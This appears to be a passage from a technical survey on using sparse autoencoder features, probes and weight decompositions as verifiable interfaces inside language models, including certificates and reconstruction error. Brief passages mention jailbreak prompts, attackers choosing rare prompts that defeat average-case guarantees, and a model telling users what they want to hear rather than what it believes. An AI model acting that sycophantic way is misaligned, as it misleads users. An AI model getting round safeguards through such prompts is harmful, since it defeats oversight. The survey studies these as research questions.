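They also need a list of the features that ordinary text uses. They run 2.24 million tokens of web text through the SAE and collect every feature that ever appears among the 64 largest. This set is the feature pool G, and M_G is a version of the proxy that may only use features in the pool. Theorem 1 then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N independent sequences of fresh text:

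$$R(M) \le \hat R(M_G) + \hat\gamma + \Delta\hat\eta + 2s(3) + s(6), \qquad \text{where } s(c) = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

R(M) is the original model's expected loss on all text from the same source. A hat marks a quantity measured on the N sequences.

- R̂(M_G) is the loss of the proxy that uses only the pool.
- γ̂ is the reconstruction loss gap, the average absolute difference between the original model's loss on a sequence and the loss of the proxy with all features available.
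- η̂ is the share of sequences that need a feature outside the pool. The two proxies can differ only on those sequences, and never by more than Δ, so each one costs Δ.
- The last two terms, 2s(3) and s(6), are sampling margins. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of N independent, bounded measurements is likely to be from the true average. The proof needs a margin for each of the three measured quantities and allows each a failure probability of δ/3.

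For Llama-3-8B with the SAE at layer 30, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms are 6.206, 0.915, 0.049 and 0.748 bits, which sum to about 7.92 bits. The model's measured loss is 5.29 bits.

The reconstruction residual affects this bound only through the loss. A large residual doesn't loosen the bound if it has no effect on the later layers, and nobody has to work out which directions affect those layers. But the bound counts the increase in loss twice, because the proxy's loss is already about 0.92 bits above the original model's and the theorem then adds the gap of 0.915.

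The missing-feature term is also more pessimistic than it looks. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every feature that appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, 89% of test sequences needed a missing feature and this term alone grew to about 15 bits, but the proxy's measured loss rose by only 0.0001 bits. This average-case certificate still contains a small worst-case argument, which here makes the bound useless even though the model's behaviour barely changed.

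### What the certificates show

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared their certificate with two other bounds. The first is a direct bound, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to the original model's test loss without using the SAE. The second is a stricter certificate, whose margin for the proxy's loss covers every possible pool of the same size at once. They describe this stricter certificate as a stress test, since the ordinary one is already valid for a pool chosen in advance. All losses and bounds in the table are in bits per token.

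| Model | SAE layer | Sequences | Measured loss | Direct bound | SAE certificate | Stricter certificate | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

They call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is a low bar for a language model. The table gives the first sample sizes at which the stricter certificate was non-vacuous. They chose these sizes by looking at many, so they call them descriptive and don't claim 95% confidence for them.

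The layer matters much more than the table suggests. The test was repeated on Llama-3-8B with SAEs at eight layers. At layer 4, the reconstruction loss gap was 10.42 bits, and the proxy's most likely next token matched the original model's less than 1% of the time. At layer 30, the gap was 0.92 bits and the match rate was 67%. For layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the measured terms alone add up to more than the loss of a uniform guess, so no amount of test data could make those certificates informative. The stricter certificate needed about 450,000 sequences at layer 20, 150,000 at layer 24, 90,000 at layer 28 and 10,000 at layer 30.

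A later layer has fewer layers after it to amplify an error, but that only partly explains the difference between early and late layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also compared the proxy with the original model only one or two layers after the replacement, and the late-layer reconstructions were already closer. Part of the early-layer failure might come from the test itself, which allowed only 64 active features, while the Llama SAEs they used normally keep 192. GPT-2 Small showed little difference between layers, so the pattern isn't universal. It is still a problem for feature contracts, because dividing a network into modules requires usable interfaces in the early and middle layers as well as near the output.

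The direct bound is tighter because it needs only one measurement and one sampling margin, so it is the better choice for bounding Llama's average loss alone. But it would be the same even if the SAE were useless, so it can't show whether features are adequate variables for describing the model. The SAE certificate can show this, at least in the limited sense of predicting text, and its separate terms help explain why it fails when it does. A large γ̂ indicates poor reconstruction, and a large η̂ indicates too little calibration text. With an eighth of the calibration text, for example, Llama's η̂ rose from 0.3% to 25% and its certificate from 7.92 to 12.05 bits, while the reconstruction loss gap hardly changed.

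However, a certificate of this kind is not yet a feature contract. It has no precondition such as z₁ ≥ 3, covers one interface at a time, and doesn't test the features' labels.

### Treating errors as independent

Once a network has SAEs at several interfaces, a statistical guarantee needs a rule for combining their errors. Suppose each of twelve layers can raise or lower the answer margin by 0.1. In the worst case they all lower it, by 1.2 in total. If the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, and the typical size of the total is

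$$\sqrt{12 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.35.$$

The total error can exceed its typical size. If each error is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the total lowers the margin by 1.0 or more on about 0.3% of inputs. A model with a margin of 0.9 would fail on those inputs and be right on the other 99.7%, but a worst-case proof couldn't guarantee anything about it.

The saving depends on the errors being nearly independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the typical total rises from 0.35 to 0.50, and if the errors are perfectly correlated, it is 1.2 again. We should expect some correlation because the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next, so when one SAE misses a direction, the next may miss it too.

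Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) defend independence as a default in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If nobody knows how X and Y are related, they estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and revise that estimate if someone finds a connection. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/ln²N twin primes up to N. Known corrections raise this by about 30%, and the corrected estimate seems to agree with numerical data, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

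By the same argument, there should be just as many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues use this to show that the reasoning is defeasible, meaning that one overlooked fact can overturn the conclusion. They also give an example closer to a neural network, a small logic circuit in which two AND gates share an input. Treating the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1, but the true probability is 1/4.

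Tracking correlations would fix such cases, but a dictionary of 131,072 features has more than 8 billion pairs. Tracking only some of them and setting the rest to zero can give impossible results. Christiano and colleagues gave an example with three variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where X and Y have covariance 0.9 and so do Y and Z. Setting the covariance between X and Z to zero gives an estimate of −1.2 for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², although a square can't be negative. They listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have and knew of no estimator with all six.

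Gross and Agrawal considered a probabilistic variant of their crosscoder proof after Christiano pointed out that they could start by assuming that features are independent, instead of assuming that they don't interact. The two assumptions can give different results even for one neuron. Suppose two features each add +1 or −1 to a ReLU neuron's input, with equal probability. Each feature alone would give an average output of 0.5, so if the features didn't interact, the neuron's average output would be 1. If they are independent, the input is 2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal probability, and the average output is 0.5. Assuming independence therefore accounts for the nonlinearity, but it is also an assumption about the data. If the two features always had the same sign, the true average would be 1, and if they always had opposite signs, it would be 0.

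In their sketch, the prover divides each feature's activations into ranges, records how often the feature falls in each, and carries these distributions through the network one layer at a time. The calculation treats the features as independent, and the errors too. It does not require a worst-case bound on e, but its result is an estimate that depends on these independence assumptions. If someone later finds that two features usually occur together, the estimate may be wrong even though every step was correct.

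The best evidence that such methods can work comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer changes it by tracking averages, covariances and sometimes higher-order relationships. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best methods had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling, which means running random inputs through the network, with the same amount of computation. At eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights and describe trained networks as a key open challenge, since training creates structure that a random network doesn't have.

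Researchers have also assumed independence when analyzing trained language models. One method for estimating how often a model produces a rare token transforms the model's final activation vectors so that the part along the token's direction is uncorrelated with the remainder. It then combines parts from different prompts as if the two were independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other unless the activations have a Gaussian distribution, and that this can bias the estimates. SAE features are far from Gaussian because each one is zero on most inputs.

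### Adding failure probabilities along a chain

Combining the probabilities of failure, rather than the sizes of errors, needs no independence assumption. *A program logic for union bounds* (2016) extends Hoare's contracts with a number β, an upper limit on the probability that the postcondition fails. When one command follows another, the two limits add:

$$\text{if } P\{A\}Q \text{ fails with probability} \le \beta_A \text{ and } Q\{B\}R \text{ with probability} \le \beta_B, \text{ then } P\{A;B\}R \text{ fails with probability} \le \beta_A + \beta_B.$$

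The chain can fail only if at least one of its parts fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. For a model with 26 interfaces, each with a failure probability of at most 0.1%, the chain's failure probability is at most 2.6%. If the failures were independent, the bound would be 2.57%, so assuming independence barely tightens it. If they all happened on the same prompts, the bound would be 0.1%.

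These probabilities have to be per prompt. If each contract instead fails on 0.1% of tokens, the limit for a 1,000-token prompt is 2,600%, which is vacuous.

A larger difficulty in carrying this rule over to neural networks is that their layers make no random choices. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018) requires the limit β to hold for every starting state that meets the precondition, which makes sense for a program that makes random choices as it runs. But module B either meets its postcondition on a given activation vector or doesn't. The randomness therefore has to come from drawing prompts from some distribution D, and β_B becomes the share of prompts for which A's output meets Q but B's output doesn't meet R.

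This share depends on A. If a developer retrains A, the new version may still satisfy Q on every prompt but produce different vectors, including many on which B fails. B's failure probability then changes although nobody has changed B, and someone has to measure it again. A worst-case contract for B avoids this remeasurement because it covers every vector that satisfies Q. The statistical version is easier to satisfy partly because it gives up some of the independence between modules that made contracts attractive.

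All 26 limits must also refer to the same prompt distribution D, and users' prompts must come from D. If the prompts that cause failures are ten times as common among real users as in the test data, the limit rises from 2.6% to 26%.

Testing the whole chain at once would often give a tighter bound on the failure probability. If 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that this probability is at most about 0.1%, without adding up 26 separate bounds. As with the SAE certificate, the main reason to test each interface separately is to find where a failure starts.

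### Rare and chosen inputs

An average-case guarantee gives very little information about rare prompts. If Llama-3-8B had the highest possible loss on one sequence in 10,000, its average loss would rise by at most 0.0017 bits, while the sampling margins in the certificate above add up to 0.75 bits. A random test set of 10,000 sequences would have a 37% chance of containing none of these sequences. If the model does something dangerous only on such rare sequences, neither the average nor the test is likely to reveal it.

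Some methods estimate the probability of rare failures better than ordinary sampling does. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. On random networks, Wu and colleagues' method estimated some probabilities to within 30%, although they were 100 times too small for ordinary sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation. A large part of their motivation is that ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event.

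But all of these probabilities depend on a chosen input distribution D. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that their certificates became vacuous when they replaced the text with random tokens. An attacker doesn't draw prompts from D. A prompt with probability one in a trillion under D is as easy to type as any other, and an attacker who finds one that makes the chain fail can send it every time.

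## The case for naming the interface with something else

The worst-case and statistical contracts both describe h with SAE features, so they must account for what the SAE leaves out. Neurons and linear probes can be read from the network exactly, without a reconstruction, because a neuron's value is an entry of the activation vector and a probe's score is a weighted sum of entries. But people can label many SAE features, whereas most neurons have no clear label, and a probe has one only because someone first collected labelled examples.

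This would be a poor trade if SAEs reliably found the network's own variables, but the evidence that they do is weak. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may differ from synthetic ones, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

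### Neuron activation patterns

A ReLU neuron is on if its output is above zero and off otherwise. An activation pattern requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and ignores the rest. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used such patterns as preconditions for a network's output. Their small example network shows how the proofs chain:

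$$v_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad v_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$
$$v_3 = \text{ReLU}(0.5v_1 - 0.2v_2), \quad v_4 = \text{ReLU}(-0.5v_1 + 0.1v_2),$$
$$y_1 = v_3 - v_4, \quad y_2 = v_4 - v_3.$$

Let the middle condition Q be "v₁ is on and v₂ is off". Every input with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 makes Q true. Under Q, v₃ equals 0.5v₁, which is positive, and v₄ is zero, so y₁ is greater than y₂. Hoare's rule of composition joins the two steps. Q leaves no reconstruction residual because it is a condition on the neurons themselves. In a larger network, the proof has to cover every value that the neurons ignored by a pattern can take.

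Gopinath and her co-authors also used layer patterns as middle conditions for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Splitting the proofs this way reduced the computation they needed. So contracts at an interface inside a network already exist, at least for small networks.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe their current tool in *Prophecy*. It records a layer's activations on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict whether the postcondition holds. Each path through the tree becomes a candidate rule, which may include thresholds such as "neuron 1 is at most 1,237". The tool passes the most widely applicable rule to Marabou. If the proof fails, it shrinks the region the rule covers, first to one example's values at the layer and finally to that single input, so it always proves something. One rule for the digit 2 in MNIST used 15 of a layer's 32 neurons. It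 was right on all 917 training images that matched it, but on test images its precision was 94.7% and it covered only 18.4% of the relevant images.

Patterns of neuron activation can cover far more inputs than the usual specifications, which only require the answer to stay the same within a small box around a known input. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) collected the neurons that are on, or off, for at least a share δ of a digit's training images. They used Marabou to prove that the network always assigns the right digit to inputs that follow such a pattern. One verified pattern covered up to 84% of test images, while boxes around the training images covered none.

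The choice of δ strongly affects which images follow the pattern. At δ = 1, 967 of the 980 test images of a zero followed the pattern for zero, but so did 20 images of other digits. At δ = 0.99, 775 images of a zero and 1 of another digit followed it, and at δ = 0.90, 111 images of a zero and none of other digits did. A lower δ adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images satisfy all its conditions.

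Many of those neurons are unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, started from the full pattern, dropped one neuron at a time, and put it back if Marabou could no longer complete the proof. For the digit 0, in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 72% to 99%. On a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, one pattern shrank from 102 neurons to 31. For the digit 0, the search took 751 calls to Marabou and kept any neuron on which Marabou ran out of time, so some of the 480 may be unnecessary. A randomised search needed only 33 calls but kept 532 neurons. For the image classifier VGG-19, whose fully connected layers have 8,192 neurons, verification was infeasible and the researchers could only estimate the patterns.

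These patterns are less useful as contracts between modules than as specifications for a whole network. The 480 neurons are spread over all four layers, so the pattern describes an entire run, not the state at one interface. The 2019 layer patterns avoid this problem. But a transformer's residual stream has no on/off neurons, so a pattern would have to refer to neurons inside an MLP layer. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also criticises activation patterns for depending on the architecture and scaling poorly.

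The larger loss is readability, because a reader can learn almost nothing about what the input is like from a list of 480 on/off conditions. Geng and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work. Someone who favours SAE features could add that these searches require the developer to choose a postcondition first. An SAE can be trained without one, and its dictionary might contain a variable that nobody had thought to write a contract about.

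### Directions found with labelled data

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activation vectors from examples with and without some property, such as prompts that do and don't ask for something harmful. Training gives a direction p, and the variable in the contract is the dot product p·h. If p has length 1, then

$$h = (p\cdot h)\,p + r, \qquad p\cdot r = 0.$$

This equation is exact, as h = ĥ + e is. An advantage of p·h is that it is linear in h and needs no encoder, so it never jumps. If h moves by 0.1, p·h moves by at most 0.1. The disadvantage is that r contains everything except one direction, and the contract has to represent r as a set, such as a ball or a zonotope.

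The earlier example shows the cost. There, w = (1, 1, 1, 1), feature 1 was at least 3, feature 2 was at most 0.5, and the reconstruction residual was no longer than 0.4, which guaranteed an answer margin of 1.7. Let p be the direction of feature 1. All we then know is that p·h is at least 2.6 and that r is no longer than 0.9. The part of w at right angles to p has length √3, so the guarantee is

$$2.6 - \sqrt{3}\times 0.9 \approx 1.04.$$

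The guarantee is weaker because the contract no longer uses the known direction of feature 2. With dozens of active features instead of two, r would be much longer and the bound would probably be vacuous. More probes would help, but each needs its own labelled data.

A probe is also the simplest case of the specification networks that Xie and colleagues proposed. They recommend training specification networks on different data from the network being verified, so that the two don't share systematic errors.

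#### Probes against SAE features

Evidence from 2025 suggests that SAE features don't capture concepts more cleanly than probes do, so their smaller leftover and free labels may not settle the matter. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes/no classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, then used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, where the researchers had expected SAEs to help. When some labels were wrong,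 SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

In one of their cases, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing that phrase with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase. A contract that requires this feature to be off would therefore admit French text about living rooms.

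In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful intent in users' prompts, which is the kind of property a safety contract would need to name. A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUC above 0.999 even on new datasets with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) absent from its training data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features could fit it, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

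They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of on h. Its AUC on the new data was 0.048 lower, so some of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction residual. In a feature contract, that information would be in the error term, where the proof can't use it.

These results support using p·h as a variable, but they don't prove that its label is right. Although a theorem about p·h ≥ 3 is exact, the claim that p·h ≥ 3 means harmful intent is still a statistical finding about the test data.

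#### The reply from those who favour SAEs

In a discussion of DeepMind's probing results, Marks, one of the researchers behind sparse feature circuits, argued that probes on a few SAE features might not generalise better than ordinary probes even if the SAE decomposed the activations perfectly. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than how well the SAE decomposes activations. His argument weakens the case against SAEs as descriptions of h, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a single variable for harmful intent.

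Marks's other argument is more serious for supervised directions, because sometimes nobody can collect data that isolates the property. A model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear may give the same answers on every example a developer can label, so a probe trained on those examples couldn't learn the difference. Marks pointed to an experiment in which he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by deleting SAE features, without any data labelled for gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words also did well on that task.

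Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with a standard dataset of grammaticality judgements. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of that dataset's labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did better than a probe trained on the faulty labels, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

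The most common reply is that an SAE can surface variables that nobody thought to label. The DeepMind team found that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating their harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before training, so SAEs were partly responsible for the linear probe's near-perfect results. But the team may not have needed an SAE to find this flaw in its data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in another dataset by inspecting SAE features, and then showed that the text most strongly activating an ordinary probe revealed the same flaw.

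A contract writer can also combine the two methods. With a JumpReLU SAE, the condition z₁ ≥ 3 is a linear inequality on h, so the feature's encoder direction can serve as p. The contract then uses a variable found by the SAE without relying on the SAE's reconstruction. The writer still has to track the rest of h as a set and test the feature's label.

### Parts of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one such method, which writes the trained weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter on any one input. The method assumes that the components that don't matter can be removed in any combination without much effect on the output. It needed too much compute for all but very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced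 a version that needs less compute and is less sensitive to training settings, and tested it on slightly larger models.

The method reached a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026). They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ that makes the sum exact:

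$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta, \qquad Wh = \sum_c u_c\,(v_c\cdot h) + \Delta h.$$

Subcomponent c computes v_c·h from the activation vector h and outputs that multiple of u_c. The numbers v_c·h could therefore be the variables at the interface. Like a probe's score, each is an exact linear function of h, but the network's own weights determine the direction v_c.

A contract for module B could then list a set S of subcomponents that matter. Let B_m be the module with each subcomponent c scaled by a factor m_c. The contract would be

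$$\text{for all } h \text{ with } P(h), \text{ and all } m \text{ with } m_c = 1 \text{ on } S \text{ and } 0 \le m_c \le 1 \text{ elsewhere}:\quad R(B_m(h)).$$

It covers the real module, because every m_c can be 1, and guarantees that nothing outside S is needed. There is no reconstruction residual, but a proof that leaves out subcomponents must still bound their effect. If |v_c·h| is at most 0.05 and u_c has length 2, removing subcomponent c changes this layer's output by at most 0.1.

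Bushnaq and colleagues train for a similar property, using an adversary that searches for the scaling factors outside S that damage the output most. This test is harder to pass than random removal, but it isn't a proof, because the search can miss a worse combination and covers only the text used in training or testing.

Many of the subcomponents have readable roles. For example, one in an attention layer responds to certain linking verbs, such as "is", and works with others to detect phrases like "it is". In the paper's own comparison, the decomposition also showed less feature splitting than transcoders.

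The main drawback for contracts is the loss of modularity. The directions v_c come from B's weights, so retraining B means proving A's side of the contract again. The same is true when a contract limits the reconstruction residual only in the directions that B reads.

Parameter decomposition needs no labels either, so the argument about unforeseen variables doesn't favour SAEs over it. The practical argument for SAEs is scale, since Gao and colleagues trained them on GPT-4 about two years before anyone decomposed the weights of this four-layer model.

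## What the reconstruction residual contains

Every contract over SAE features has to allow for the reconstruction residual e, and how hard that is depends on what e contains. If e is small and contains nothing that later modules use, an error bound can easily cover it. But e may hold information that module B needs. B's contract has to cover every vector within ε of the reconstruction, including vectors where that information is different, so the contract can be false even if the network always gets the answer right.

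### From unexplained variance to length

Researchers usually report FVU, which is a ratio of squared lengths, whereas ε is a length. The square root of FVU gives the typical length of e relative to the centred activation vector (h minus the average activation vector). This is about 32% for an FVU of 10%, and 10% for an FVU of 1%. An SAE therefore has to cut its FVU to a quarter of its value to halve the typical length of e.

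In the four-dimensional example above, the least favourable reconstruction was (3, −0.5, 0, 0), which has length 3.04. If we take that as the centred length, an FVU of 10% gives an e of length 0.96 and a guaranteed margin of 0.58, and an FVU of 1% gives a guaranteed margin of 1.89. The guaranteed margin falls to zero at an FVU of about 17%.

Lengths in a real model are much larger. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) measured an average distance of about 82 between two activation vectors at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. The distance between two unrelated vectors is typically √2 times the distance from each to the average, so a typical centred vector there has length about 58. An FVU of 10% then corresponds to an e of length about 18.

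An average can also hide large errors on a few tokens. Suppose that on 99% of tokens the squared error is 9% of the average squared length of a centred activation vector, and on the remaining 1% it is 109%. The FVU is 10%, but on one token in a hundred the residual e is slightly longer than a typical centred activation vector.

### The part that larger dictionaries leave behind

Training a larger SAE shrinks e, but Gao and colleagues found that the error falls with dictionary size as a power law plus a constant, which suggests that no dictionary can eliminate it. They speculated that activations contain something denser than sparse features, such as Gaussian noise.

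Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error in and above that floor. They ran 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the vectors, tested them on the rest, and reported the results as R², the share of variance that a prediction explains.

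A weighted sum of the entries of h explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the squared length of e for most SAEs, with worse fits in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or the number of active features, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions y₁ and y₂. The first is either off or on at strength 3, and the second is either off or on at strength 2. With both on, the vector is 3y₁ + 2y₂, and its squared length and its dot product with the fixed vector a = 3y₁ + 2y₂ are both 13. With only the first on, both are 9. So if e consists of rare features at nearly right angles that the SAE hasn't learned, a linear function of h should predict e's squared length well. Engels and colleagues think this is the main reason for their result.

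The direction of e was harder to predict. The best linear map from h explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in e, and less for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. The map captures more than shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than h, but a map that only corrected for this would give predictions pointing in the same direction as h. The actual predictions had a cosine similarity with h of only about 0.5.

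Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of e linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew with the number of active features held fixed, while the linear error shrank. At some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little. When they extrapolated to very large dictionaries, some linear error remained, so the floor seems to contain both kinds.

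Larger SAEs also mostly have high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by the same constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. A contract writer could therefore use a small SAE to find the inputs that will determine ε for a larger one, and perhaps write a precondition that excludes them.

### What the two parts are made of

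To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that only some of what a network represents takes the form of sparse directions. If there are n true features with activations wᵢ and directions yᵢ, and the SAE has learned the m most common ones with some inaccuracy, then

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(h)}_{\text{not sparse at all}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i y_i - \hat w_i \hat y_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

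Introduced error is error that the SAE itself adds, such as a feature with a slightly wrong direction or activation. They hypothesize that linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense part, and that nonlinear error is mostly introduced. The distinction matters for contracts because absent features are potential variables that nobody has named yet, while introduced error is an artifact of the SAE.

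They tested whether the regression could separate these sources when the answer was known. They used SAE reconstructions in place of activations, since the true features are then the SAE's own, and added noise in two places. The regression should classify noise added to the activations as dense and noise added to the SAE's output as introduced. Its estimates correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the matching kind of noise, and at most 0.14 with the other kind. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so its success depends on real activations being structured like SAE reconstructions.

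Three tests on real activations weakly support the hypothesis. The squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from h than that of the linear error, as expected if the nonlinear error contains fewer absent features. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points easier for another language model to explain. Both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, so even the linear error isn't made up only of clean features that a larger dictionary would capture.

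The third test is the most relevant to contracts. Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part recovered the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more than its share. So even if the SAE introduced the nonlinear error, a proof cannot drop it, because the real activation vector includes it and the later layers respond to it.

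They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. Replacing the encoder with a better search for codes lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error. SAEs on the components that feed into the layer predicted 4 to 14% of it. The SAE's own output predicted 50%, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that output.

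### Whether the network depends on the error

In March 2024 Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 small were "pathological". He replaced each activation vector with either its reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original, and measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence. In the residual stream, the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random vector. For attention layer outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

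A random vector may be the wrong baseline for SAE errors. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a random direction lies mostly in the second group. In October 2024, Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. At layer 6, moving along this direction changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same length did. The difference between two real activations gave roughly the same result. An earlier attempt to fix the baseline was flawed because its directions included the negative of the original activation, which has a large effect by itself.

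Lee and Heimersheim's result means that e is about as disruptive as a shift of the same length between real activations, and that SAEs don't seem to have a special defect. It doesn't make the errors harmless or show that the gap has vanished. Lee and Heimersheim mostly compared averages, and they found considerable variation between layers that they couldn't explain.

This counts against modelling e in contracts as noise that is equal in all directions. Real errors probably change the answer margin more than a random residual of the same length would, because the network is more sensitive to their directions. A statistical contract would have to measure their effect on real text, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate does.

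Short errors may do less harm. When Lee and Heimersheim gradually lengthened the perturbation, the predictions barely changed at first and then moved steadily away. If every e were short enough to stay on this plateau, later modules would mostly absorb it. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activation vectors out of SAE features and found no such plateaus around them, even after matching some statistical and geometric properties of real ones. A worst-case contract for module B covers every vector that its allowed codes can produce, and many of those resemble the artificial vectors more than the real ones. The network may therefore be least tolerant of errors on vectors that the proof must cover but that don't occur in practice.

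#### Removing error nodes from a circuit

The strongest evidence that networks use what is in e comes from a circuit for a grammar task. Given "The girls that the assistants hate", a model has to continue with "go", not "goes", so it must remember that "girls" is plural and ignore "assistants". Researchers reran the sparse feature circuits method on Gemma 2 2B and, in all but the last two layers, replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last token with their average values. This reduced the model's score to 0.13, on a scale where the full model gets 1 and a model with every node averaged gets 0.

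They then restored some SAE features to their values in an undamaged run. Restoring one layer 18 feature, which stands for a plural subject, had no effect. Restoring the 25 most important features at that layer raised the score to about 0.6, and doing so at both layers 18 and 19 raised it to roughly 0.8. Restoring three features in each of layers 16 to 21 recovered the full score. The error nodes in layers 14 to 17 mattered most, while averaging only those from layer 18 onwards had very little effect.

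The residual e seems to hold components that the network later combines into features. The researchers suspect cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each compute part of a feature and no single SAE captures enough of it. They tried to check this with a crosscoder but couldn't train a good one. A simpler possibility is that the middle-layer SAEs missed some ordinary features. The experiment also didn't separate linear from nonlinear error. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the error nodes might be important only because they cancel damage that the SAEs introduce. Ablations can also mislead because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for what was removed.

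A contract would have trouble under any of these explanations. Suppose the interface is at layer 17 and the subject's number is mostly in e. Module A can't guarantee "the subject is plural" as a condition on features. Module B can't guarantee the right verb, even though the network itself has no difficulty with the sentence, because some of the errors allowed within ε of the reconstruction make the subject singular. Proving a smaller ε helps only if the remaining errors are too small to change the verb.

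Google DeepMind's harmful-intent probe scored lower on SAE reconstructions, but this is weaker evidence because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

### Measurements on newer SAEs

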